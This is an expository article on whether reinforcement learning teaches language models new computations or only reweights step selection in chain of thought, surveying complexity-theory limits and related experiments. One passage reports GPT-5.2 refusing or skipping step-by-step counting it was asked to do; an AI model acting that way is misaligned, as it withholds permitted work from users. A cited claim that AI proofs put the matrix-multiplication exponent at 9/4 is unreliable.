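# Composing Skills Through Chain of Thought: Does Reinforcement Learning Need to Add New Mechanisms to a Model's Weights?

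## What does it mean to compose skills through written steps?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It often does better on hard problems if it writes out intermediate results before it answers. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to improve these written steps. The training works, but researchers disagree about what it adds to the network. Some think the model already had the simple skills before this training, which only changes which skill the model applies at each point, while the written text carries partial results from one skill to the next. If so, reinforcement learning need not add any new mechanism to the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the network computes. Others think the training builds something new, either a general ability to combine skills or new skills made out of old ones.

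### Generating text, and training on it

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One forward pass runs the tokens so far through the network's fixed stack of layers and yields a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In the notation of *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026), the model draws a token *y*ₛ from π(· | *x*ₛ₋₁) at step *s*, and the next input is *x*ₛ = (*x*ₛ₋₁, *y*ₛ). Later passes can also use activations computed at earlier tokens, but only the drawn token goes from the output of the last layer back to the input of the first, where the next pass can run it through every layer.

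A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and then uses as input. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) represents answering directly as P(*y* | *x*), the probability of answer *y* given problem *x*, and answering after writing a chain *z* as P(*z* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Three kinds of training recur in the literature. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make each token of the solutions it is given more probable. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model samples its own solutions, a checker scores each one 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and training raises the expected score. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), like most papers, calls this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. In rejection fine-tuning, the model also samples its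 own solutions, but the developers discard those with a wrong answer and run supervised fine-tuning on the rest. "Base model" here means the model before the reinforcement learning in question, even if it has had other training.

The hybrid differs from reinforcement learning in how it treats failures. GRPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in this work, samples a group of attempts at one problem and scores each by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so failed attempts also change the weights. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, point out that if a solution contains a nonsensical step but reaches the right answer, rejection fine-tuning trains the model to repeat that step, while GRPO discourages it as long as it appears more often in failures than in successes.

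Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* sampled attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Researchers use large values of *k* to test whether a base model can already reach solutions that it rarely produces.

### Two functions and one string

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 25 small string functions for their experiments in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Let *g* be the one that appends the reverse of a string to the string itself, and *f* the one that deletes adjacent repeated letters. Suppose a model reliably computes each function on its own, which makes them primitives for that model. The model is then prompted to compute *f*(*g*("moon")).

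If the model writes its steps, it first produces *g*("moon") = "moonnoom" and then applies *f* to get "monom". This is externalized composition. In latent composition, the model has to answer at once, so it must start writing "monom" without having written "moonnoom", and any representation of the intermediate string exists only in the network's activations.

Composing the two functions in writing takes three operations. Step selection is choosing what to do next, which here means *g*, then *f*, then stopping. Step execution is doing the reversal and the deletion correctly. Read-back is finding "moonnoom" in the text when it is time to apply *f*, and using that string instead of the original "moon". In this example, each failure produces a different wrong answer. A model that stops too early answers "moonnoom", one that applies the functions in the wrong order answers "monnom", and one that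 applies *f* to the string in the prompt answers "mon". An incorrect reversal gives some other misspelling.

A single response can contain more than one kind of mistake. Yuan and colleagues give an example from a fine-tuned model that was asked to interlace "vptqj" with "nar" and then attach the output of a second function. The model's working lists the letters v, n, p, a, t, r, q in the right order, but its final string is "vnpartqj", which swaps the t and r. This is a read-back error. The second function never appears in the response, which is a selection failure.

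Models do use the intermediate results they write, at least when trained to. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to do long multiplication step by step, then overwrote single values in its chain of thought. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4, the model wrote 8493 × 7 = 59471 instead of 59451, as expected if it were computing from the altered digit. Some edits did not have the expected effect. The most common failures were in easy sub-problems such as multiplying by 1, where the model copied the original number and ignored the digits it had just written. So a model can write an intermediate result without using it in the next step.

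### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that reinforcement learning adds no new mechanism can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before.

(a) Training doesn't change how the model executes the primitives *f* and *g*, though it may still have to build the mechanisms that find intermediate results or decide on the next step.

(b) Read-back exists already as well, and only step selection shifts.

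(c) Even the computation that selects steps exists already, and training merely reweights it.

(b) can hold even when (c) is false. Just after writing "moonnoom", the base model might give a probability of 0.6 to announcing the answer and 0.3 to applying *f*. If its activations already register that a function is still pending, training can strengthen the influence of that signal and swap the two probabilities, which is (c). If nothing in the network tracks pending functions, training has to build something that does. The primitives and read-back would be unchanged, so (b) would hold, but (c) would be false.

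Barzilai and colleagues give the most explicit version of the view. They treat a model as a fixed set of tasks σ₁, …, σ_J, each of which maps the whole text so far to one next token. At step *s* the model's score for each candidate token is a weighted sum of the tasks' outputs, and training can change only the weights *w*(*s*, *j*). Fine-tuning moves probability between tasks, in their words, "without altering their internal behavior". Since each task receives the entire text and has to locate its own input there, read-back is part of what is frozen, which makes this at least (b). Their justification is closer to (c), since they argue that fine-tuning with a small learning rate approximately learns a new linear combination of features that pretraining has already fixed. They assume all of this in order to prove theorems about learning, so the theorems are not evidence for it.

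*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a rival theoretical paper, shows that (a) can hold without (b). It starts from a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) that can execute only single steps. It proves that outcome-only reinforcement learning teaches this network to chain a limited number of steps, and that a new pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens feed the next computation, emerges during training. In this setting, the single-step skills stay intact, but the network has to learn the routing between them.

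Experiments are needed to show which of these pictures fits a large pretrained model. There is some reason to expect the model to have read-back from the start, because finding and copying earlier text is useful in almost all ordinary prose and code. There is less reason to expect it to track which of several nested functions is still pending, because that skill is more specialized.

### New behavior and new mechanism

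Much of the argument in the literature runs together two questions: whether the trained model does something it could not do before, and whether its weights contain a computation they did not contain before. A little arithmetic shows how far apart the answers can be. Take a problem that needs ten correct selections in a row, and a base model that makes each with probability 0.3 and executes every step perfectly. A complete solution has probability 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million, and 1,024 attempts will turn one up roughly 0.6% of the time. Now raise each selection to 0.95. A single attempt succeeds about 60% of the time. By any practical test the model has a new ability, and yet nothing has happened except that ten preferences moved. (Training would need easier problems to begin with, since at six in a million it would almost never see a reward.)

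Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a criterion for the behavioral question. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviors already in this set more frequent, and creation if it enlarges the set. They use a practical criterion because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero, which makes a strict criterion useless. They put behaviors that require a series of improbable intermediate steps in a separate category, at the edge of the accessible support, and the ten-step problem belongs there. Training a model to solve it could count as creation under this definition and still satisfy (c).

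The reverse is also possible. A model might learn to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)) within a single forward pass while still writing both lines, so that its mechanism would be new but its outputs would look the same. Only studies of the network's internals can detect this, and their findings are mixed. The earlier studies collected in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) mostly find that post-training strengthens, reuses or bypasses circuits, which are groups of components that jointly perform an identifiable computation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), by contrast, reports attention heads that hardly matter in the base model but become critical after training on mathematics.

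Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2026) and Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (*Select and Improve*, 2026) lean towards the view that training selects among patterns the model already has. Yuan and colleagues hold that models learn new skills, and Abdulsalam and colleagues that they build new strategies. Some of this disagreement is about words. Yuan and colleagues count a strategy as new if it combines existing abilities to solve previously unsolvable problems, and a defender of (b) can accept every such case. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise a more serious challenge, because their trained models merge several primitives into one written step, and the weights must contain a computation that performs the merged step. Venhoff and colleagues support (b) more clearly than (c), because if training teaches a model *when* to use a skill,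 the mechanism that determines when could itself be new.

### What the view predicts

If reinforcement learning mainly changes step selection, four things should follow.

1. Execution of single primitives should barely change, and the effect of training should sit at the points where the model decides what to do. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested something close to this on 120 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. They let a base model write the text and substituted the reinforcement-learned model's token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Pass@1 rose from 10.00% to 18.44%, against 19.32% for the trained model itself. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found in four other model pairs that the trained model's preferred token was almost always among the base model's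 top five. (They write that there were no exceptions, but their own table shows some, at up to 0.12% of positions.) And *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), which sorts tokens by a rough word-based rule, finds that useful corrections fall disproportionately on planning words and not on arithmetic. This is good evidence for (a). It says less about (c), because the trained model has to run at every position to supply the substitutes, and the computation that picks them may be new. One result does bear on (c): Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to open with the word "Alright" and recovered 35% of the gain. A fixed word requires no computation to choose.

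2. Very small changes to the weights should suffice. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, in a model with over seven billion. Reinforcement learning took it from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while supervised fine-tuning of equal size reached 83%. It is hard to see how 26 bytes could specify a new circuit from scratch. The size of the gain is less certain, since another table in the same paper takes its baseline from earlier work and puts the untrained model at 88.2%. Averaged over six benchmarks in that table, the 13 numbers bring the model from 40.3% to 50.1%, and full training brings it to 55.2%. Nor does a small sufficient change prove that ordinary training makes a small one. Akgül and colleagues reproduced the effect of full reinforcement learning with an add-on of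 0.27–0.49% of the model's parameters, which sounds tiny, but 0.27% of seven billion is still about 19 million numbers.

3. The gains should vanish when the chain of thought is erased, because the partial results have nowhere else to go. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains models on logic problems with guidance from Lean, a program that checks proofs. When the models had to answer without written reasoning, their average lead over the strongest competing method was between 0.33 and 0.78 percentage points, and it was larger when they could write. That fits the prediction, though a lead over a competitor is not the same as a gain over the base model. The prediction also needs a restriction. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found tasks on which training without any reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training with it. These were tasks where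 the written chain had little influence on the answer in the first place. Erasing the chain is therefore only informative on problems that the model cannot already do in its head, so to speak, and an experimenter has to establish that beforehand.

4. Training should fail when a primitive is missing, since there is nothing to select. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produces composite reasoning only in models that already have sufficient command of the separate skills, and Yuan and colleagues saw the same dependence when they moved a model from string functions to number puzzles. A failure of this prediction would hurt the view badly, because it would mean that outcome rewards had built a primitive. Its success helps much less. Someone who believes that reinforcement learning constructs a new mechanism for combining skills would also expect that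 mechanism to be useless without skills to combine.

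## What can a model compute by writing steps that it cannot compute in one pass?

The erasure test needs problems that a model cannot solve without its chain of thought. Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires, can identify some of them before anyone trains a model. These problems require externalized composition because, once the input is long enough, no choice of weights lets a model solve them in a single forward pass.

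### Why one pass is shallow

In a forward pass, each layer can use only what the layer below has produced, so a network with *L* layers can carry out only about *L* rounds of dependent operations. A longer prompt adds positions that the network processes in parallel, but it adds no layers. Writing steps adds depth because the model feeds each new token back in at the bottom layer, so a chain of *T* tokens takes information through *T* passes in sequence.

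Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal must pass through, one after another, before it reaches the output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. Polynomial size means that the number of gates is at most some fixed power of the input length *n*. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in a single layer.

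Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, summarize the argument that a forward pass is in TC0. One builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer, then connects the circuits layer by layer. The circuits for attention use majority gates to average over up to *n* positions. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit has fixed depth. The argument assumes that the network stores each number in O(log *n*) bits, so precision grows slowly with the length of the input. With a fixed number of bits, the network is in the smaller class AC0, which has no majority gates and provably cannot decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

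*CEILING OF A TASK* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists multiplication, division and sorting among the problems in TC0. The number of steps in the schoolbook method is therefore a poor guide to whether a problem needs written steps.

### A list of shuffles

The standard example of a problem that seems to need written steps is multiplying a list of permutations. For example, five cards start in the order ABCDE, and there are two shuffles. Shuffle *p* moves the first card to second place, the second to third and the third to first. Shuffle *q* does the same with the last three places. The task is to apply *p*, *q*, *p*, *q* in that order.

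A model can write the running product, which is the order of the cards after each shuffle: CABDE, CAEBD, ECABD, ECDAB. Writing each order takes one primitive, applying one shuffle to the current order. Step selection is trivial because the next step is always the next shuffle in the list. For read-back, the model finds the latest order in the text.

To answer in one pass, the network has to combine the shuffles in its activations. It can combine neighbors in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes three rounds for 8 shuffles and ten for 1,024. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed. Some lists allow a shortcut. When adding numbers modulo 60, for example, order doesn't matter, so the network can count how often each number occurs. This doesn't work for shuffles, because their order matters. Applying *p* then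 *q* gives CAEBD, but *q* then *p* gives EABCD.

The 60 even permutations of five objects form a group called A5. David Barrington proved in 1989 that multiplying a list of A5's elements is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with log *n*. Constant-depth circuits can therefore multiply A5 lists of every length only if TC0 and NC1 are the same class.

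Almost every expert believes that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody had proved it by September 2026, when He and colleagues listed the question as open. A month earlier, Kolaitis and Sengupta had said it was open whether TC0 even differs from P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, which would be easier to show. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, responded to AI-generated proofs that separate VP from VNP (an algebraic version of P versus NP) and show that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Neither result separates TC0 from NC1, so the claim that a model cannot multiply long lists of permutations in one pass still depends on a conjecture.

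### What each length of chain adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *THE EXPRESSIVE POWER OF TRANSFORMERS WITH CHAIN OF THOUGHT*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write. Let CoT(*t*(*n*)) stand for the problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) intermediate tokens on an input of length *n*. Their main result is

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*),

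where TIME and SPACE are the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within that many steps or that much memory. A transformer with *t*(*n*) written steps also needs no more than about *t*(*n*)² + *n*² steps of ordinary computation, up to logarithmic factors. These bounds give the following hierarchy.

| Tokens written | Problems the model can solve |
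|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Only problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About *n* | All regular languages, and nothing beyond context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P |

Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize in one reading of the input. The card problem is an example, with the 60 possible orders as the states. A model with a linear chain of thought can solve it by writing down the current order after every symbol.

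According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, later work tightened the bound in the logarithmic row by showing that chains of this length stay within TC0. Intuitively, a chain of about log *n* tokens from a fixed vocabulary has only polynomially many possible values, so a shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written.

Even linear chains cannot handle all context-free languages, which include nested structures such as matched brackets, unless some algorithm can parse those languages in roughly quadratic time. The fastest method that Merrill and Sabharwal cite takes about as long as matrix multiplication. Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, which would have made this method roughly quadratic. With the value of 9/4 that Aaronson describes, the method takes about *n*^2.25 time.

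The proof that written steps add power constructs a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, writing one token per machine step to record what the machine did. To continue, the transformer needs the symbol now under the machine's head. It sums the past head movements to find the current position, looks for the last step at which the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that step. This read-back takes some engineering because attention produces averages, so the same position can appear as different fractions at different points in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a "layer-norm hash", which turns a pair of numbers into a vector that depends only on their ratio, so that two vectors match exactly when the underlying positions do.

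The construction also relies on a somewhat idealized network. Each attention head averages equally over its best-scoring positions, a token cannot attend to itself, and the normalization step can act on a chosen part of the activations. The upper limits hold with or without these assumptions. The construction uses different weights for each Turing machine. Whether a single fixed model could run any procedure from a prompt is a separate question.

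### Composing functions without writing

Some limits on composition have been proved without assuming any conjecture. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers prompts that list the values of two functions, such as each person's mother and each person's profession, and then ask a question that combines them, such as the profession of John's mother. It proves that a single attention layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if *H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log *n*, where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* is the dimension of each head's output, *p* is the number of bits per number and *n* is the number of names.

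The proof divides the problem among three imaginary people. Faye knows the professions, Grace knows the mothers, and Xavier has to answer. Attention adds up contributions from all tokens, so everything in Faye's part of the prompt reaches Xavier as a few partial sums, *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits in total. Faye must compute these sums without knowing who John's mother is. A full table of professions takes *n* log *n* bits to specify. If Faye's sums take fewer bits than that, at least two different tables will produce the same sums, and for some question Xavier will get one of them wrong.

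The bound is weak in practice. With 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, it starts to apply at about 5,300 names. Even for enormous tables, the minimum error rate it guarantees never exceeds one third. It also covers only a single layer, as Peng and colleagues stress.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. In their task, each function takes the previous result together with a new piece of the query: *i*₁ = *f*₁(*w*₁), *i*₂ = *f*₂(*w*₂, *i*₁), and so on up to *i*_L. An *L*-layer decoder cannot compose *L* such functions unless its width grows as a power of *n*. A small network can do the task easily with *L* + 1 layers, or with only one layer if it writes out *L* intermediate results. Written steps can therefore substitute for depth on this task, and the proof relies on no unproven assumptions.

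However, the theorem applies only to prompts far longer than any used in practice. Its condition is *Hdp* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)), where *Hdp* is the product of heads, dimension and precision. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even a network with *Hdp* = 2 would need a prompt of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens before the theorem applied. The result describes how requirements grow, and gives no reason to expect a large model to fail to compose two functions in its activations. Whether real models can do this on two-hop questions is an empirical matter.

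### How many steps a problem needs

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how short a chain of thought can be in an idealized network where each attention head attends to exactly one position. They proved that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input's length for computing parity (whether the number of ones is odd), finding the middle digit of a product, finding the median of a list and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

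The proof fixes a fraction of the input symbols, chosen so that the attention heads attend to them. Each activation then depends on only a few of the remaining symbols. If the chain is short, fixing a few more symbols determines every token in it, and with it the answer. But parity depends on every bit, including those still free, so a short chain cannot compute it. By a similar argument, a chain of meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, would have to be longer than any polynomial in *n* for this kind of network to solve parity.

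*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a different idealization, the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Wherever the text is split, the information the model can use from before the split to produce the next token is limited to a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of individual tokens. Under this restriction, deciding whether ones outnumber zeros, finding three numbers with a given sum and finding paths in graphs all require chains whose length grows at least in proportion to the input's. A BAPO also needs a chain to follow a trail of pointers, but the chain only has to be as long as the trail, which can be much shorter than the input.

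Which problems are hard depends on which of these idealizations is used, so a lower bound of this type applies to real transformers only as far as its idealization describes them accurately. Parity requires a chain of linear length with single-position attention, but a BAPO needs no chain for it, because one bit can summarize everything before the cut. Majority requires a chain of linear length for a BAPO, although a single gate of a TC0 circuit computes it.

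Experiments with models fit the linear bounds fairly well. Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on instances with size parameters from 5 to 101. With reasoning on, it solved nearly all of them, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the size. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the size grew. When limited to 50 or 100 words, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy on the triplet and graph problems, while 200 words were enough for the largest instances.

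In the counting task, when the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to count the ones step by step, it often refused, or skipped the steps and gave a wrong total. With hidden reasoning on, it solved the same problems. The model evidently could carry out the steps but did not always do so. Reinforcement learning could repair this kind of failure by changing only which steps the model selects.

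### The ceiling of a task

Most of these theorems are about whether a suitable network exists. He and colleagues asked what an already trained model can do once someone removes the content of its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

ceiling = sup over *C* of Pr[*C*(*x*, *r*) = *y*(*x*)],

where *x* is a random input, *y*(*x*) the correct answer, *r* a string of random bits, and *C* ranges over TC0 circuits of a given depth and size. Any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is itself such a circuit, so the ceiling applies to it as well.

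A task can be serial to different degrees. It is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits is right on every input, average-case serial if the ceiling on their accuracy stays below 1 by a fixed margin, and maximally serial if that ceiling is no better than guessing. Random lists from A5 are maximally serial, with a ceiling of 1/60. If nearly all the shuffles in the lists leave the cards in place, the task is still inherently serial, but a shallow circuit can pick out the few real shuffles and the ceiling approaches 1. For S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, a circuit can count the odd permutations to find out whether the product is odd or even. That rules out half of the answers and raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1/120 to 1/60. The A5 and S5 figures assume a slightly strengthened form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

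Three theorems follow, and they hold however the model was trained.

- *Necessity.* Replace the chain with something that does not depend on it, such as filler or a repetition of the question, and accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. What remains is a shallow replacement followed by one forward pass.
- *Depth.* Suppose a shallow procedure tries to imitate the model's chains, and let η be the average distance between its distribution of chains and the model's. The model's accuracy minus the ceiling is at most η. For a model that is right 80% of the time on long A5 lists, any shallow imitation must be off by at least 0.78, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.
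- *Locality.* When the chain ends, a shallow circuit can already read the answer from the input and the chain with at least the model's own accuracy, because the model itself produces the answer in one more pass. All the serial work is therefore in the chain.

These results depend on the number of passes growing with the input, not on the model writing text. The theorems also cover some experimental models that feed a vector of activations back into the network instead of a token.

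He and colleagues then trained small transformers on the permutation problem. Networks that wrote the running product reached 1.000 accuracy on A5 lists of up to 128 elements. When the chain was erased, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, where guessing would give 0.0167. In a separate experiment with lists of 32 elements, the team stopped supervised training early and continued with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The resulting models got between 71% and 80% of the lists right with their chain, and under 2% without it.

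The fall to chance also happened on groups whose ceiling is 1, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. A model that has learned to answer from its chain may have no other method. A more informative test is to train networks without a chain from the start, with the correct running product as a target at every position. On lists of 128, such networks added numbers modulo 60 perfectly but scored at chance on A5. On a third group, whose ceiling is also 1, they reached only 0.25 because training never found the shortcut that exists.

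As expected, deeper networks without a chain of thought correctly tracked the product of A5 elements over longer sequences. Networks with two layers were correct for about the first 8 elements, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight layers for about 110.

The results for large open models also need careful interpretation. He and colleagues restated the A5 problem as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of lists of four rotations and 29% of lists of eight. With filler in place of the chain, no model in the Qwen3 family exceeded 3%. But accuracy fell similarly on the groups with a ceiling of 1, where He and colleagues had expected almost no drop, and four steps are far too few for an asymptotic theorem to apply. The loss reflects how these models approach the problem and does not show that solving it in one forward pass is impossible.

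On ordinary mathematics, replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 points on the 2025 AIME. Without a chain, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 problems, and the largest model solved the most. The highest achievable accuracy on these benchmarks is unknown.

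Erasing the chain also erases the answer, which the model has usually written by the end. When Qwen3-32B kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its chain on the 2024 AIME, its accuracy was 13.3%, 33.3% and 60.0%, and the kept part already contained the correct answer for 15.8%, 38.3% and 68.3% of the problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, since the model could still find the sentence with the answer. These tests show that the final pass cannot redo the work, but not that each written step contributed to the next.

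Models trained with reinforcement learning also lost accuracy when filler replaced their chains of thought. He and colleagues evaluated 22 Qwen3 checkpoints trained with GRPO, most of them rewarded either for correct answers or at random, and excluded three whose answers did not depend on their chains. On MATH-500, they report accuracy losses of 0.29 to 0.66 for the other 19, so some lost considerably less than the four models above. If training had moved computation from the text into the forward pass, accuracy without the chain should have risen. Two models rewarded for correct answers had both early and late checkpoints, and their accuracy without the chain fell from 0.26 to 0.21 and from 0.27 to 0.19. Their accuracy with the chain also fell, so neither run is a good example of successful training.

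### What the limits leave to training

If TC0 and NC1 differ, then on long enough serial problems reinforcement learning can raise accuracy above the one-pass ceiling only by changing what the model writes. This supports one part of the view under test, that text carries the partial results. It doesn't help decide between the three strengths of the claim, because a model must write out the steps whether it has only reweighted old skills or has built a new mechanism for choosing or executing steps.

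The theorems also don't show that a given model already contains the operation needed at each step. Merrill and Sabharwal choose weights that contain it, and the small networks of He and colleagues had to learn the multiplication table of A5 from supervised examples. The next step in that task is always the next element in the list, so any improvement in their reinforcement learning run must have come from better execution or read-back, not from step selection. This is not a direct counterexample, because the networks were half-trained and their primitives were unreliable, but it shows that an outcome reward can affect more than the choice of steps.

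These limits do not apply to short problems. If eight layers can track a product of about 110 permutations, a model with dozens of layers has more than enough depth to combine two or three primitives in one pass. Training could therefore produce macro steps, single written steps that each carry out several primitives, like those Abdulsalam and colleagues found after reinforcement learning.

In practice, learning seems to set a tighter limit than depth. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity with chains that recorded only every *k*-th intermediate result, and training worked up to a *k* of about 3. In the corresponding A5 experiment by He and colleagues, four-layer networks stayed at chance even when they had to multiply two elements per written step. Networks of the same depth had tracked about 30 elements in a single pass when they were trained on the correct product at every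 position. When the final answer was the only target, networks without a chain learned nothing on A5 at any length. An outcome reward gives no more information than a final-answer target about the work done inside a pass, so there is reason to doubt that it would often build large macro steps from scratch.

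## Can a model with fixed weights carry out any procedure if prompted correctly?

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs a different set of weights for each Turing machine. In practice, developers train one model and give it a different prompt for each task. If a model with fixed weights could run any procedure described in its prompt, reinforcement learning would never have to change the weights to make a computation possible. Several groups have proved results of this kind, but these results don't show that the training adds nothing to the weights.

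### One set of weights for every program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, construct a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function when given a suitable prompt. Each function φ has a prompt π that works for every input *x*. Given π and *x*, the transformer writes a chain of thought and finishes with text from which a simple routine can extract φ(*x*).

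The prompt is a program. Qiu and colleagues use a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move a head by one cell, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a given digit, or halt. For example, five instructions are enough to flip one digit:

- 0: if the cell holds 1, jump to instruction 3
- 1: write 1
- 2: halt
- 3: write 0
- 4: halt

As in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the chain of thought records each step of the run. If an ordinary Turing machine needs *t* steps for a task, the chain needs at most about *t* log *t* steps, so using one set of weights for every task adds little length.

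Qiu and colleagues set the weights by hand and assume exact arithmetic and idealized attention. Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that longer runs need more bits per number and a longer context window (the stretch of text the network can process at once). In their view, the proof therefore describes a family of ever larger models. A deployed model has a fixed window, and software outside the network has to select what goes into it.

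### Reading at the front, writing at the back

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, overcome the limit of a fixed context window with a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system stores its memory as a string of symbols and has a finite list of rules. At each step it matches the first few symbols to a rule, appends the symbols the rule specifies to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

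As a toy example, take a string of letters with one capital, and three rules that each look at the first two letters.

- If both are lower case, append the first letter.
- If the second is a capital, append the first letter as a capital.
- If the first is a capital, append it in lower case.

| Memory | First two letters | Appended |
|---|---|---|
| a b C d | a b | a |
| b C d a | b C | B |
| C d a B | C d | c |
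| d a B c | | |

The letters are still in the same order if the string is treated as a loop, but the capital has moved one place to the left, from c to b. Schuurmans and colleagues use a mark like this to represent the head of a Turing machine. Moving the head to the right takes many more steps because a mark can travel only leftward, so it has to go almost all the way around the loop while other marks record where it started. With *n* symbols in memory, simulating a left move takes 2*n* steps and a right move takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. For 100 symbols, a left move takes 200 steps and a right move takes 980,400.

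A language model also reads text and appends to it, so it can take the place of the rules. The software gives the model a fixed prompt followed by the first two symbols of the string, appends the model's reply to the end of the string, and moves forward one symbol. In ordinary generation, the model instead continues from the most recent text. Most rules append one symbol, which keeps the memory at a constant length. Only the few that append two let the system use more memory than its input takes up.

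Schuurmans and colleagues translated a known universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Each rule applies to a pair of symbols. They put copies of the full rule set into a single prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and removed all randomness from its output. The model applied all 2,027 rules correctly. At each step of a computation it receives only the prompt and one pair of symbols, so this finite test covers computations of any length.

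Google later retired the Gemini model that the group had used in a follow-up test, so *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) repeated the demonstration with Llama 4, whose weights are public. This version has 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. An automated search used the rules that Llama 4 got wrong to revise the prompt by trial and error, until the model applied every rule correctly.

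In these demonstrations, the model only has to find an entry in the rule table and copy it. The table determines which step to take, and the outer software reads back the next two symbols.

Cui and colleagues show that what the system can compute depends on the outer software. If the software replaces old text with a summary whenever the window fills up, as many coding tools do, the whole system has constant memory and can recognize only regular languages, so it cannot even check additions of arbitrarily long numbers. If the software instead appends one symbol at a time to the end of a long string, as described above, the same kind of network has memory proportional to the length of its input.

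### Networks that have learned nothing

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested networks with random weights. An untrained network cannot use a rule table in its prompt, so they instead trained an encoder and a decoder on all 1,857 rules, leaving the network's weights frozen. The encoder turns each of the Lag system's symbols into a vector, the network processes two of these vectors, and the decoder turns the output back into a symbol.

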